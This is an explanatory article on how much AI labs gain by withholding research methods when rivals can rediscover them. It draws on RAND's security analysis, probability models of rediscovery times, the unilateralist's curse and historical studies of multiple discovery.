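# Limits of withholding AI research ideas when other labs can find them independently

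## What does it mean to withhold a research idea?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems make progress partly by finding better methods, such as a new way to lay out a neural network or a cheaper way to train one. For about a decade, the largest of these companies published many such findings, much as universities do. Since 2023, the leading developers have published less, published later, or left out the useful parts. A company that keeps a method secret has some control over its own staff and documents, but none over researchers elsewhere who work on the same problem with similar tools and may find the same method without seeing the company's work. How much secrecy achieves depends heavily on how soon this independent discovery happens.

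### Algorithmic insights

A lab that withholds a research idea is withholding an algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems materially better, more efficient or easier to deploy.

The standard example is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers described in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer lets each word in a passage draw directly on the other words, and it learns how much weight to give each one. Albergotti (2024) points out in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that the paper's wide circulation did much to advance language models, including OpenAI's GPT series.

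A second example is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A developer gives a language model many problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics exercises with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks them right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model to make the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. No person has to grade the attempts, so the developer can repeat the process at very large scale.

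Insights like these differ from the other ingredients of an AI system because they are not physical things or files. Compute is the processing power that runs experiments and trains models, data is the material a model learns from, and weights are the numbers that training produces, which amount to the finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude all three from their definition of insights, along with machine-learning knowledge that is already public. The distinction is imperfect, because someone who has the weights can sometimes work out part of the method behind them.

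A thief who copies a model's weights can run that model at once, with no further research. Someone who learns an insight gets no working model, but can apply the idea to every model they build afterwards, provided they have the compute, data and engineers to use it. Together, such insights can have a large effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. That estimate covers the whole field's progress over a period when research was mostly open, so it doesn't measure the value of a single withheld idea.

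### Degrees of withholding

Withholding an insight means deciding not to publish or share it, for a time or for good. The mildest form is delay. In early 2023, Google told its researchers that they could release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in products, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

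A developer can also publish a partial description. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published many papers, but that the papers had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, typically treat such numbers as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Rivals can use the measurements to judge how far OpenAI has come, but they can't learn its methods from them.

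Sharing only with selected recipients is stricter still. Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous behaviour may see information the public does not. Anthropic and OpenAI want control over what these evaluators publish, partly because they fear techniques will reach competitors, according to an October 2026 Reuters report relayed in РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"). Safeguards under consideration include supervision by company staff and a ban on evaluators working for several labs at once. Anthropic said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it usually removes confidential information but does not demand full editing rights.

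The most extreme form of withholding is full secrecy, where the developer never describes the method to anyone outside. Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, and the executive looked at him as though he were crazy.

### Two motives

Google's 2023 rule had a commercial motive. The company worried that its published papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, whose success had caught Google off guard. In an interview with The Verge that year, which Fox Business quoted, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a different reason for withholding research. He expected AI to eventually become extremely powerful and thought it was a bad idea to give such technology to everyone. He said OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely.

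These motives call for different amounts of secrecy. A company that wants a commercial lead may be content with six months, long enough to ship a product first. A company that fears misuse has a harder task, because the danger begins once any careless or hostile developer has the method, however that developer got it. Independent discovery costs the first company some revenue, but it may entirely defeat the second company's purpose unless someone has used the delay to prepare.

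The two look the same from outside, and companies don't always say which one applies. Anthropic was fairly explicit in 2024, when it told Albergotti that it would publish all of its safety research but hold back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. Safety can also be a reason to disclose. Pachocki acknowledged that his measurements would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he published them anyway because he thought shared safety standards were more urgent.

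### Publication practice at AI companies

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is the best-documented case. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes that report. The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some researchers could not publish a paper at all if it would reveal secrets of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

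Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the lab also blocked work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding such results is closer to protecting a reputation or avoiding a quarrel than to guarding an algorithmic insight.

The many outlets that carried this story all drew on the same Financial Times reporting, so the number of articles doesn't make it more reliable. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. The general shift toward less openness is no longer in much doubt, because the lab's co-founder Demis Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that under commercial pressure some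 work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame but understandable.

Evidence about disclosure across the industry as a whole is limited. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Part of that fall comes from changes to the index, because the researchers revised their criteria and added four companies that all finished in the bottom half. The added companies can't explain why Meta dropped from 60 to 31 or Mistral from 55 to 18, although the new criteria might explain some of those drops.

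The bigger problem is that the index covers much besides methods, including training data, energy use and economic impact, so a company could publish every technique it finds and still score badly. Stanford HAI rates DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as quite opaque, even though all three have released weights for anyone to download. Stanford's separate AI Index for 2026 found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, with little disclosure about how developers train them, according to an Axios report relayed by Anews. That finding is more relevant to withheld methods, and it fits what the labs' own staff describe.

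### How a rival obtains a withheld insight

Publication is the easiest way for a rival to learn a method. Once a developer closes it off, four routes remain.

- **Theft or leak.** An intruder copies code or documents, or an employee says too much.
- **Staff moves.** A researcher joins a competitor and takes along what they know.
- **Inference from a product.** Outsiders study how a system behaves, what it costs and how fast it answers, and work out what its makers did.
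- **Independent discovery.** The rival's own researchers find the method themselves.

Staff moves may matter more than theft in ordinary times. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). The data don't show which ideas they took with them, and nobody outside the companies knows. Still, when Albergotti asked staff at top labs how secrecy affects progress, they tended to say it doesn't, because people change jobs so quickly that the labs might as well publish. Hassabis disagrees. He thinks the retreat from open research has slowed the field, though he didn't say by how much.

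Secrecy may even make staff more likely to leave. Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's tighter publication rules made it less appealing to research-minded staff. The only evidence is that the departures coincided with the tighter rules, and former employees also mention rivals' pay, stock and low morale.

Whether outsiders can infer a withheld idea depends on the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, while outsiders easily noticed the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A rival can also train its own model on a product's outputs, which is called distillation. This copies some of the product's capability but doesn't necessarily reveal the method behind it.

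A developer can guard against the first three routes by encrypting files, limiting how much any one departing employee knows, and restricting what a product's interface reveals. These measures don't block the fourth route, because a rival who finds the method independently doesn't need the developer's people, documents or product.

### What it takes to guard an insight

RAND's study is the most systematic account of what security against the first three routes would involve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely. They catalogued 44 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques an adversary could use to obtain an insight. Most came from an earlier RAND study on protecting weights. Six apply specifically to insights, including drawing a researcher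 out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and exploiting what former employees know.

The experts rated how feasible each technique would be for attackers of different strength. They judged that even amateurs could use several of them, including using exposed passwords and former employees, and they worried most about human sources. Because these are judgements rather than counts of incidents, they can't show how often insights leak.

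How hard an insight is to guard depends on four properties. The first is size, since one person can memorise a short idea but not tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, because a technique that many engineers need for their daily work could leak through any of them. The third is the medium, as an idea may be in code, in slides and in several people's heads at once. The fourth is observability, or how much an outsider can tell from the product. Unlike model weights, insights can't be kept on a few secured servers. Valuable insights are not inherently easier to protect. The transformer was among the most consequential ideas in the field, yet workshop participants thought that a similar insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

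Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and adds more.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attack | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; private internal test systems |
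| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Formal compartments; screening of new staff; no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Cryptographic barriers between compartments; strict travel rules; shielded rooms |
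| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work; living quarters on site; nobody in two top compartments |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The measures at the fourth and fifth levels would change how a laboratory works, and some might need government help. Strict compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. The experts largely agreed that defending against states requires strong protection and that such protection is expensive, but they disagreed about whether it is worth it.

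Withholding a research idea preserves an advantage for at most the idea's shelf life, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as how long an insight stays valuable to its holder in particular. An insight can lose that value because something better replaces it or because another party discovers it independently. Whichever happens first ends the advantage, even if nothing has leaked. Suppose a method would leak after eight months under lax security, and a rival would find it unaided after ten. Perfect security would then extend the advantage by two months.

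Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for weeks while others might stay uniquely valuable for years, but they don't estimate how long any particular insight would stay valuable. They also leave the likelihood of independent discovery outside the scope of their study.

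## How much delay can withholding buy?

A simple probability model can show how long independent discovery might take, given the number of rivals who might find the insight and how fast each one works. Nobody outside the labs can observe either input for a secret method, so the numbers in the example below are illustrative and don't forecast how long any real technique would stay secret.

### From one rival to five

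Suppose a developer withholds an insight while one rival works on the same problem, and the rival has the same chance of finding it each month until it succeeds. If the rival's mean wait is 30 months, that chance is about one in 30. The probability that the rival still lacks the insight after *t* months is e^(−t/30), so the rival has a one-in-three chance of finding it within a year and an even chance by month 21. The mean is longer than 21 months because a few very long waits raise it.

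If the rate of discovery is constant, past effort doesn't shorten the expected wait. A rival that has searched for two years without success still has 30 months to go on average. This property, called memorylessness, is unrealistic for a team that is visibly closing in on an answer, but it makes the model easy to use because the rival's starting date doesn't matter.

Suppose there are five such rivals, each working alone. One of them is five times as likely to make the discovery in a given month as a single rival would be, so the first discovery takes 30 ÷ 5 = 6 months on average. Four rivals then remain, and the mean wait for the next discovery is 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 months. The last three waits average 10, 15 and 30 months, so the last rival finds the insight after 68.5 months on average. Any given rival still waits an average of 30 months, because the others keep their discoveries secret.

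Withholding therefore gives the developer six months of delay if its goal is to be the only one with the insight, but 30 months if its goal is to keep the insight from one particular careless company.

Rivals' rates of discovery can be added even when some rivals are faster than others. Suppose one rival has a mean wait of 10 months and the other four have mean waits of 60 months each. The first discovery still comes after six months on average, but the fast rival now has a 60% chance of making it. Together, the four slow rivals shorten the average wait from 10 months to six.

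*Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) uses the same constant-rate assumption to model competing scientists. Heesen cites studies of patents and of papers in several sciences, which found that researchers' output roughly fits the statistical pattern a constant rate would produce. These studies are decent evidence about a researcher's output across many projects, but weaker evidence about how long any one idea takes to find.

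### If the first rediscoverer publishes

The gap between six months and 30 exists only if the rivals also withhold the insight. If the first rediscoverer publishes, all five have it after six months on average. If each rediscoverer has a 50% chance of publishing, a given rival waits just under 12 months on average. Even a 10% chance cuts that wait from 30 months to about 25.

These figures assume that everyone can use an idea as soon as it is published, which is optimistic. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to track how scientific papers spread through the American economy, and found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years. Citations overstate the delay, because the citing researchers have to finish and publish their own work first, and AI labs probably read one another's papers sooner than that. But labs still need time to learn and engineer a published idea,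 and the model leaves that time out.

### Leaks and the demonstration effect

Rivals can also get the insight through a leak, and the leak rate adds to the rates of the other routes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how soon attackers and defenders obtain a restricted AI system by adding the rates of independent development, theft, leaks and distillation. If the mean wait for a leak is 12 months, the monthly rate for the first rival rises to 5/30 + 1/12 = 1/4, and the mean wait falls from six months to four.

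A delay of twelve months is plausible. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that detailed information about a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. His figure covers ordinary industry, where rivals could often buy the product and take it apart.

If the leak reaches all five rivals at once, a given rival gets the insight after 8.6 months instead of 30. Preventing the leak therefore delays the first rival to get the insight by two months, but delays a given rival by more than 21 months. A developer that is concerned about a particular dangerous rival benefits much more from good security than one that only wants to stay ahead of everyone.

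Releasing a product can also speed up rivals' search for its method, even if the maker never explains it. Through this demonstration effect, rivals learn that the problem has a solution, so they can put more people on it and abandon approaches that don't fit what they see. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier economic model by Choi in which two firms race through two stages without knowing how hard the first one is. When one firm completes that stage, the other learns that it is easier than feared, so early success always helps the opponent.

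If the demonstration effect triples every rival's rate of discovery and nothing leaks, the first rival finds the insight after two months on average, and a given rival finds it after 10. The table shows how the changes combine.

| Conditions | First rival | Any given rival | Last rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery only | 6 months | 30 months | 68.5 months |
| First rediscoverer publishes | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
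| Possible leak to all rivals | 4 months | 8.6 months | 11.7 months |
| Demonstration effect, no leak | 2 months | 10 months | 22.8 months |
| Demonstration effect and possible leak | 1.7 months | 5.5 months | 9.4 months |

Once a product has revealed that the method exists, preventing leaks delays the first rival by only about a third of a month. The table's figures apply when the developer releases the product as soon as it has the insight. If the developer withholds the product too, rivals catch up at the slower rates until release, but the developer earns nothing from the insight in the meantime.

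### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats each rival's search as independent, but AI labs read the same public papers, buy similar chips and hire from the same small group of people. A new result or tool can bring all of them close to an idea at once. Commey notes that his model also rules out such common shocks.

Suppose that half of the undiscovered ideas are ripe, with a mean wait of six months for each developer, and the other half are unripe, with a mean wait of 54 months. The average is still 30 months. But developers find ripe ideas nine times as often as unripe ones, so an idea that a developer has just found is very probably ripe. The first of five rivals then finds it after a mean of about 2.2 months instead of six, and a given rival after 10.8 months instead of 30. The developer's success is evidence that others are close, and a model with independent rivals leaves this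 out.

Some ideas need experiments that few organisations have enough compute to run. If only one of the five rivals has enough, the wait for the first rediscovery returns to 30 months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how common such ideas are. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. All 36 were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3.

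Developers could have produced half of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue even if they had been limited to eight H100s, Nvidia chips that labs use by the thousand, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Many groups outside the frontier labs could therefore rediscover ideas like these. The compute needed for the more demanding techniques doubled each year, however, so the number of groups able to rediscover those may be shrinking. The catalogue also can't include techniques that labs have kept secret, which may need more compute than the ones it covers.

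When ideas build on one another, a rival may need the withheld idea before it can start on the next. Suppose an advance requires three ideas in a fixed order, and a rival working alone needs an average of 30 months for each, or 90 months in total. If five rivals work without sharing, the first to find all three ideas needs about 40 months on average, compared with six months for the first to find a single idea. If the rivals share each idea as they find it, the first to finish needs an average of only 18 months.

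Delays can therefore add up to more than the single-idea model predicts, mostly because the rivals keep secrets from one another. This assumes that nobody finds a way around the missing idea. In machine learning, several techniques can often do roughly the same job, so the three-step chain is probably close to the worst case for a rival.

### The unilateralist's curse

After independent discovery, the original developer no longer decides alone whether the insight stays secret. If *N* developers hold it and each has a probability *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the example, the original developer and its five rivals eventually all hold the insight. If each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of the six does is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. With only two holders, it is 19%.

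Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this problem for people who all want to do good. Each person estimates whether an action, such as publishing a dangerous result, would help the world, and acts alone if they think it would. Each estimate contains some random error. The most optimistic person determines whether the action is taken, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is badly wrong.

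The effect is large even in small groups. Suppose an action's harm equals one standard deviation of the errors people make in judging its value. One person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea, but with four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

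One of the paper's historical cases of independent discovery is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was shielding policy from public scrutiny. The governments' agreement on secrecy didn't matter once someone outside the group knew the mechanism.

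The 47% figure needs care when applied to AI companies because it counts every publication, including beneficial ones, and treats the six decisions as independent. Commercial rivals all have a reason to stay quiet, so a 10% chance of publishing may be too high for most of them. But one holder with a policy of openness can make publication likely even if the others rarely publish. If five holders each have a 2% chance of publishing and the sixth has an 80% chance, there is an 82% chance that at least one publishes.

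Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Holders of an idea can discuss the decision, though discussion may spread the secret, or they can act only when the case for action looks unusually strong. In one version of the model, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, while each of four decision-makers should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. Using a higher threshold requires no communication, but each holder has to guess how many others there are, which is hard when they are all keeping the same secret.

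Holders can also leave the decision to one person or body. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards action. It also cites scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for easily misused information. Such arrangements bind only those who take part. The wider case for deferring to the group is also contested. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support that case.

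### Sharing and the race to discover

So far, the rivals' choice to publish or stay silent has been an assumption. Philosophers and economists have modelled why competitors choose one or the other, mostly in academic science. Scientists usually give all the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, which seems to reward secrecy until publication. Yet most scientists accept what the sociologist Robert Merton called the communist norm, the expectation that they share their findings with everyone.

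Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argues that competing research programmes could all benefit from an agreement to share. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out his reasoning and applies it to developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Strevens considers three effects that sharing might have:

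- It raises each programme's chance of success at every point in time.
- It brings every programme's discovery forward by the same amount of time.
- It speeds up every programme by the same factor.

In all three cases, sharing does not change a programme's probability of winning, provided that its competitor would also have succeeded eventually. Sharing makes every programme more likely to reach the goal or helps it get there sooner.

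Suppose five developers are racing to find the same insight, and each would take 30 months on average to find it alone. If sharing doubles everyone's speed, the first discovery comes after three months on average instead of six, and each developer still has a one-in-five chance of making it.

The result fails when sharing helps some competitors more than others. If sharing doubles the speed of only one developer, that developer's chance of winning rises to one in three, while the other four drop to one in six each. The first discovery still comes sooner, after five months, but those four now have a reason not to share. According to the LessWrong post, unequal gains are plausible in AGI development, and the leaders of successful groups tend to believe they are ahead, so they would expect to lose by sharing.

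The post is more hopeful about sharing safety research, which should barely change who wins and would benefit every developer that cares at all about safety. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* makes an exception for safety techniques that also make a competitor's models more capable. This exception may be large, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

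Heesen doubts that scientists need an agreement to share their results. In his model they race through a series of stages, and whoever completes a stage can publish it for credit or keep it secret to get a head start on the next. He proves that scientists who want as much credit as possible will publish every stage immediately, provided that later stages don't earn more credit relative to their difficulty than earlier ones.

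He gives an example with two equally fast scientists and two stages, each worth 16 points of credit, where the second stage takes a third as long as the first. If both publish, each expects 16 points. A scientist who withholds the first stage while the other would publish it expects 17. Both therefore withhold, and each again expects 16, but the project takes longer.

AI development resembles this example much more than the case where everyone publishes. The LessWrong post predicts that most of the profit will come from the last stages, when a company can sell a finished system, and the big labs now publish less, which fits that prediction. Heesen mentions a similar problem with the laser. The physicists Schawlow and Townes published the theory before anyone had built a working device, and they seem to have lost the race to build one partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

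Sharing doesn't always speed up discovery. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) assumes that researchers stay with their topics, whereas *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) lets them leave. In the second model, some scientists may drop out once others have published the easy stages, even though they would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution had counted. If three of five rivals left, the mean wait for the next idea would rise from six months to 15. *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?* (2026) also finds that sharing helps only under some conditions, because discovery depends on both the mix of approaches researchers try and the accuracy of their information.

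## How often do scientists make the same discovery independently?

The history of science is an obvious source for the real discovery rates that the model of waiting times requires. Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call such cases multiples and call a discovery made by only one person or team a singleton. If most discoveries are multiples, a developer that withholds an idea should expect someone else to find it.

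### From 148 cases to 1,434

In 1922, the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, in the article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Their cases range from sunspots, which four astronomers found in 1611, to the telephone. Ogburn thought that once people had boats and steam engines, a steamboat was very likely to follow. He was less sure about the wheel, which people had probably invented only once.

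The dates in the list give a rough idea of rediscovery times. Of the first 16 entries, mostly from astronomy, ten have the same year for every discoverer. In the other six, the gap ranges from six to 93 years. The gaps look short partly because, as Ogburn noted, nobody has reason to invent a thing again once it is widely known. A rival who would have needed another ten years therefore never appears in the list.

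Robert Merton, the sociologist who described the communist norm, took the claim further. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a singleton, or discovery made only once, is usually one that others would have made if the first finder hadn't. The claim is hard to refute, because its defenders can say of any singleton that publication stopped others from making the same discovery.

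Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described a detailed study he and Elinor Barber had made of 264 cases of multiple discovery. He thought genius still mattered, and described a genius as someone whose discoveries would otherwise have taken a whole group of less gifted scientists to make. If he is right, rivals would still find an idea that an exceptional researcher withheld, but it might take several of them.

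The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compiled the largest list of discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the list took a decade of searching by hand and contains 1,434 cases between 1350 and 1990, or only about two a year.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the law professor Mark Lemley argued that inventions, too, are often made independently by more than one person. The telephone is the usual example, since Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions within hours of each other. Commercial inventors resemble AI companies more than academic scientists do, because they compete for revenue and have reason to keep their work secret until they file. But filing dates don't show whether one inventor had heard about the other's work.

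### What chance alone would produce

Even if scientists made discoveries purely at random, some would find the same idea. If many scientists each have a small, independent chance of finding each available idea, the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that an idea has exactly *k* discoverers is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, where λ is the average number of discoverers per idea.

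If λ is one, scientists miss 37% of the ideas, find 37% once and find 26% more than once. So they find 63% of the ideas, and about 42% of those discoveries (26 out of 63) are multiples.

A developer that has just found an idea should care about the share of discoverers whose idea someone else also finds. This share is higher than the share of discoveries that are multiples, because each multiple has at least two discoverers. With 100 ideas and 100 discoverers, 63 discoverers find an idea that someone else also finds, and 37 are alone.

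| Average discoverers per idea | Missed | Found once | Found more than once | Discoveries that are multiples | Discoverers with company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% | 63% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% | 86% |

The average of one is an assumption. Nobody can count the ideas that everyone missed, so researchers estimate λ from the multiples they know about. The Poisson formula predicts λ/3 three-way discoveries for every two-way discovery, so if λ is one, there should be one three-way discovery for every three two-way discoveries. The estimate is reliable only if the formula is right, and the known multiples don't fit it well.

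### Too many discoverers

Ogburn and Thomas named nine claimants to the invention of the telescope. In a Poisson model where ideas average one discoverer each (λ = 1), fewer than one idea in 800,000 would have nine or more. Some of the telescope claims are doubtful, but Li and colleagues also found more ideas with many discoverers than the model predicts, using much larger data.

They needed a way to find multiples without reading millions of papers, and they used a citation measure called the disruption index. For any paper, it sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (N_i), those that cite both (N_j), and those that cite only the references (N_k). The index is

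D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 30 cite only its references, the new paper's score, D, is (60 − 10)/100, or 0.5. A high score suggests that researchers now cite the new paper instead of the older work. Li and colleagues argue that a paper's main competitor is its most-cited reference, which typically receives about 40% of all citations to the paper's references. They therefore treat a high-scoring paper as having displaced that reference.

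They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, grouped those that had displaced the same reference, and counted each group as one multiple discovery. For example, Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper on what machines can compute are in the same group because both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel.

Large groups were much more common than they would be under a Poisson distribution. Merton's and Simonton's lists showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton had the wrong mathematics but was right that discoveries are inevitable.

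The long tail counts against the simple Poisson model, but it is weak evidence of inevitability. It describes how discoverers are spread across multiples but doesn't give the share of all breakthroughs that are multiples. A long tail can also appear when many ideas have hardly any discoverers. Suppose half of all ideas are easy and average 1.8 discoverers, and the other half are hard and average 0.2. The overall average is still one, but ideas with five or more discoverers are five times as common as in the simple Poisson model.

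Besides differences in difficulty, another possible cause is that scientists influence one another through conferences, gossip and early drafts, so one team's progress may prompt several others to try. The distinction matters for withholding because rivals would go on finding easy ideas whether or not anyone published them, but secrecy would remove some of this prompting. We can't tell from group sizes alone how much each cause contributes.

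### Does a shared reference mean the same discovery?

Li and colleagues' method assumes that two papers that displace the same reference have solved the same problem. To support this, they sorted papers into 292 fields and checked how often high-scoring papers were in the same field as the reference they displaced. They shared a field 62% of the time, while two papers picked at random would do so only 1.5% of the time.

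Almost any paper would beat the random benchmark, because scientists mostly cite work from their own field. The fields are also as broad as molecular biology, which contains thousands of separate problems. Two papers could both displace a classic on neural networks even if one improves translation and the other speech recognition.

Even when two teams clearly report the same discovery, they may not have made it independently. Li and colleagues' main example is the structure of DNA, which they credit both to James Watson and Francis Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model, so this case looks more like a leak than a rediscovery.

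The method also misses real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the disruption index fails when two papers on the same discovery cite each other. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/psi meson, and each paper cited the other. Later physicists cited both, and the index counts this as continued reliance on older work. The two papers scored −0.64 and −0.11, far below the cut-off that Li and colleagues used. Without the mutual citations, they would have scored 0.80 and 0.085.

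Li and colleagues' data are especially incomplete for AI research because they counted only journal articles, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The transformer paper, which appears in a separate list of breakthroughs nominated by scientists, has a D of just 0.03.

Kim and colleagues traced many random paths along citations and trained a model to represent each paper by two lists of numbers, one for the earlier work it draws on and one for the later work that draws on it. Two papers on the same discovery should have nearly identical second lists, because later researchers use them in the same way. Pairs of papers already known to report the same Nobel-winning discovery were each other's closest matches.

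In a collection of more than 300,000 physics papers, this method found 18,417 closely matched pairs from the same year. Kim and colleagues checked by hand the 80 papers that had more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 were part of a simultaneous discovery, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. The other 34 had an independent counterpart, as their authors acknowledged. Without this check, the count of independent discoveries would have been nearly twice as high. The search was also limited to papers from the same year, so it can't show how often scientists rediscover something later.

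### Protein structures

Duplicate discoveries are easier to identify in structural biology. Researchers determine a protein's three-dimensional shape by experiment and deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. If two teams study the same protein, others can compare the two shapes directly, without having to judge how similar two theories are.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, uses protein data to examine what scientists gain by publishing first. Li and colleagues also used protein data and counted 880 multiple discoveries between 1999 and 2017. These had the same long tail as the historical lists, so the tail is less likely to come from historians' preference for famous coincidences or from a quirk of citations.

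In Li and colleagues' data, two structures count as the same discovery if their proteins are more than 50% similar, so even here the match is approximate. Structural biologists also know which protein structures nobody has solved yet, so several teams can work on the same one. AI developers often lack such a clear target until they see a rival's product.

### Failed searches and loose matches

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, argues that lists of discoveries made more than once show only that independent discovery is possible. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would imply a rate of about 49% if there were 300 important discoveries in total, but about 0.05% if there were 300,000. A proper estimate would have to start with a set of problems and follow everyone who worked on them, including those who failed.

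Merton acknowledged that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others were trying, so they can't say how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. He warned that if funders supported only one or two groups per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

Compilers have also been generous about what counts as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas included the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace's version was much more detailed than the one Kant had published 41 years earlier. They also paired Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who wrote on hydrostatics more than 1,800 years later, when Archimedes' work was already in print. They did leave out the circulation of the blood, because the two candidates' contributions were too different.

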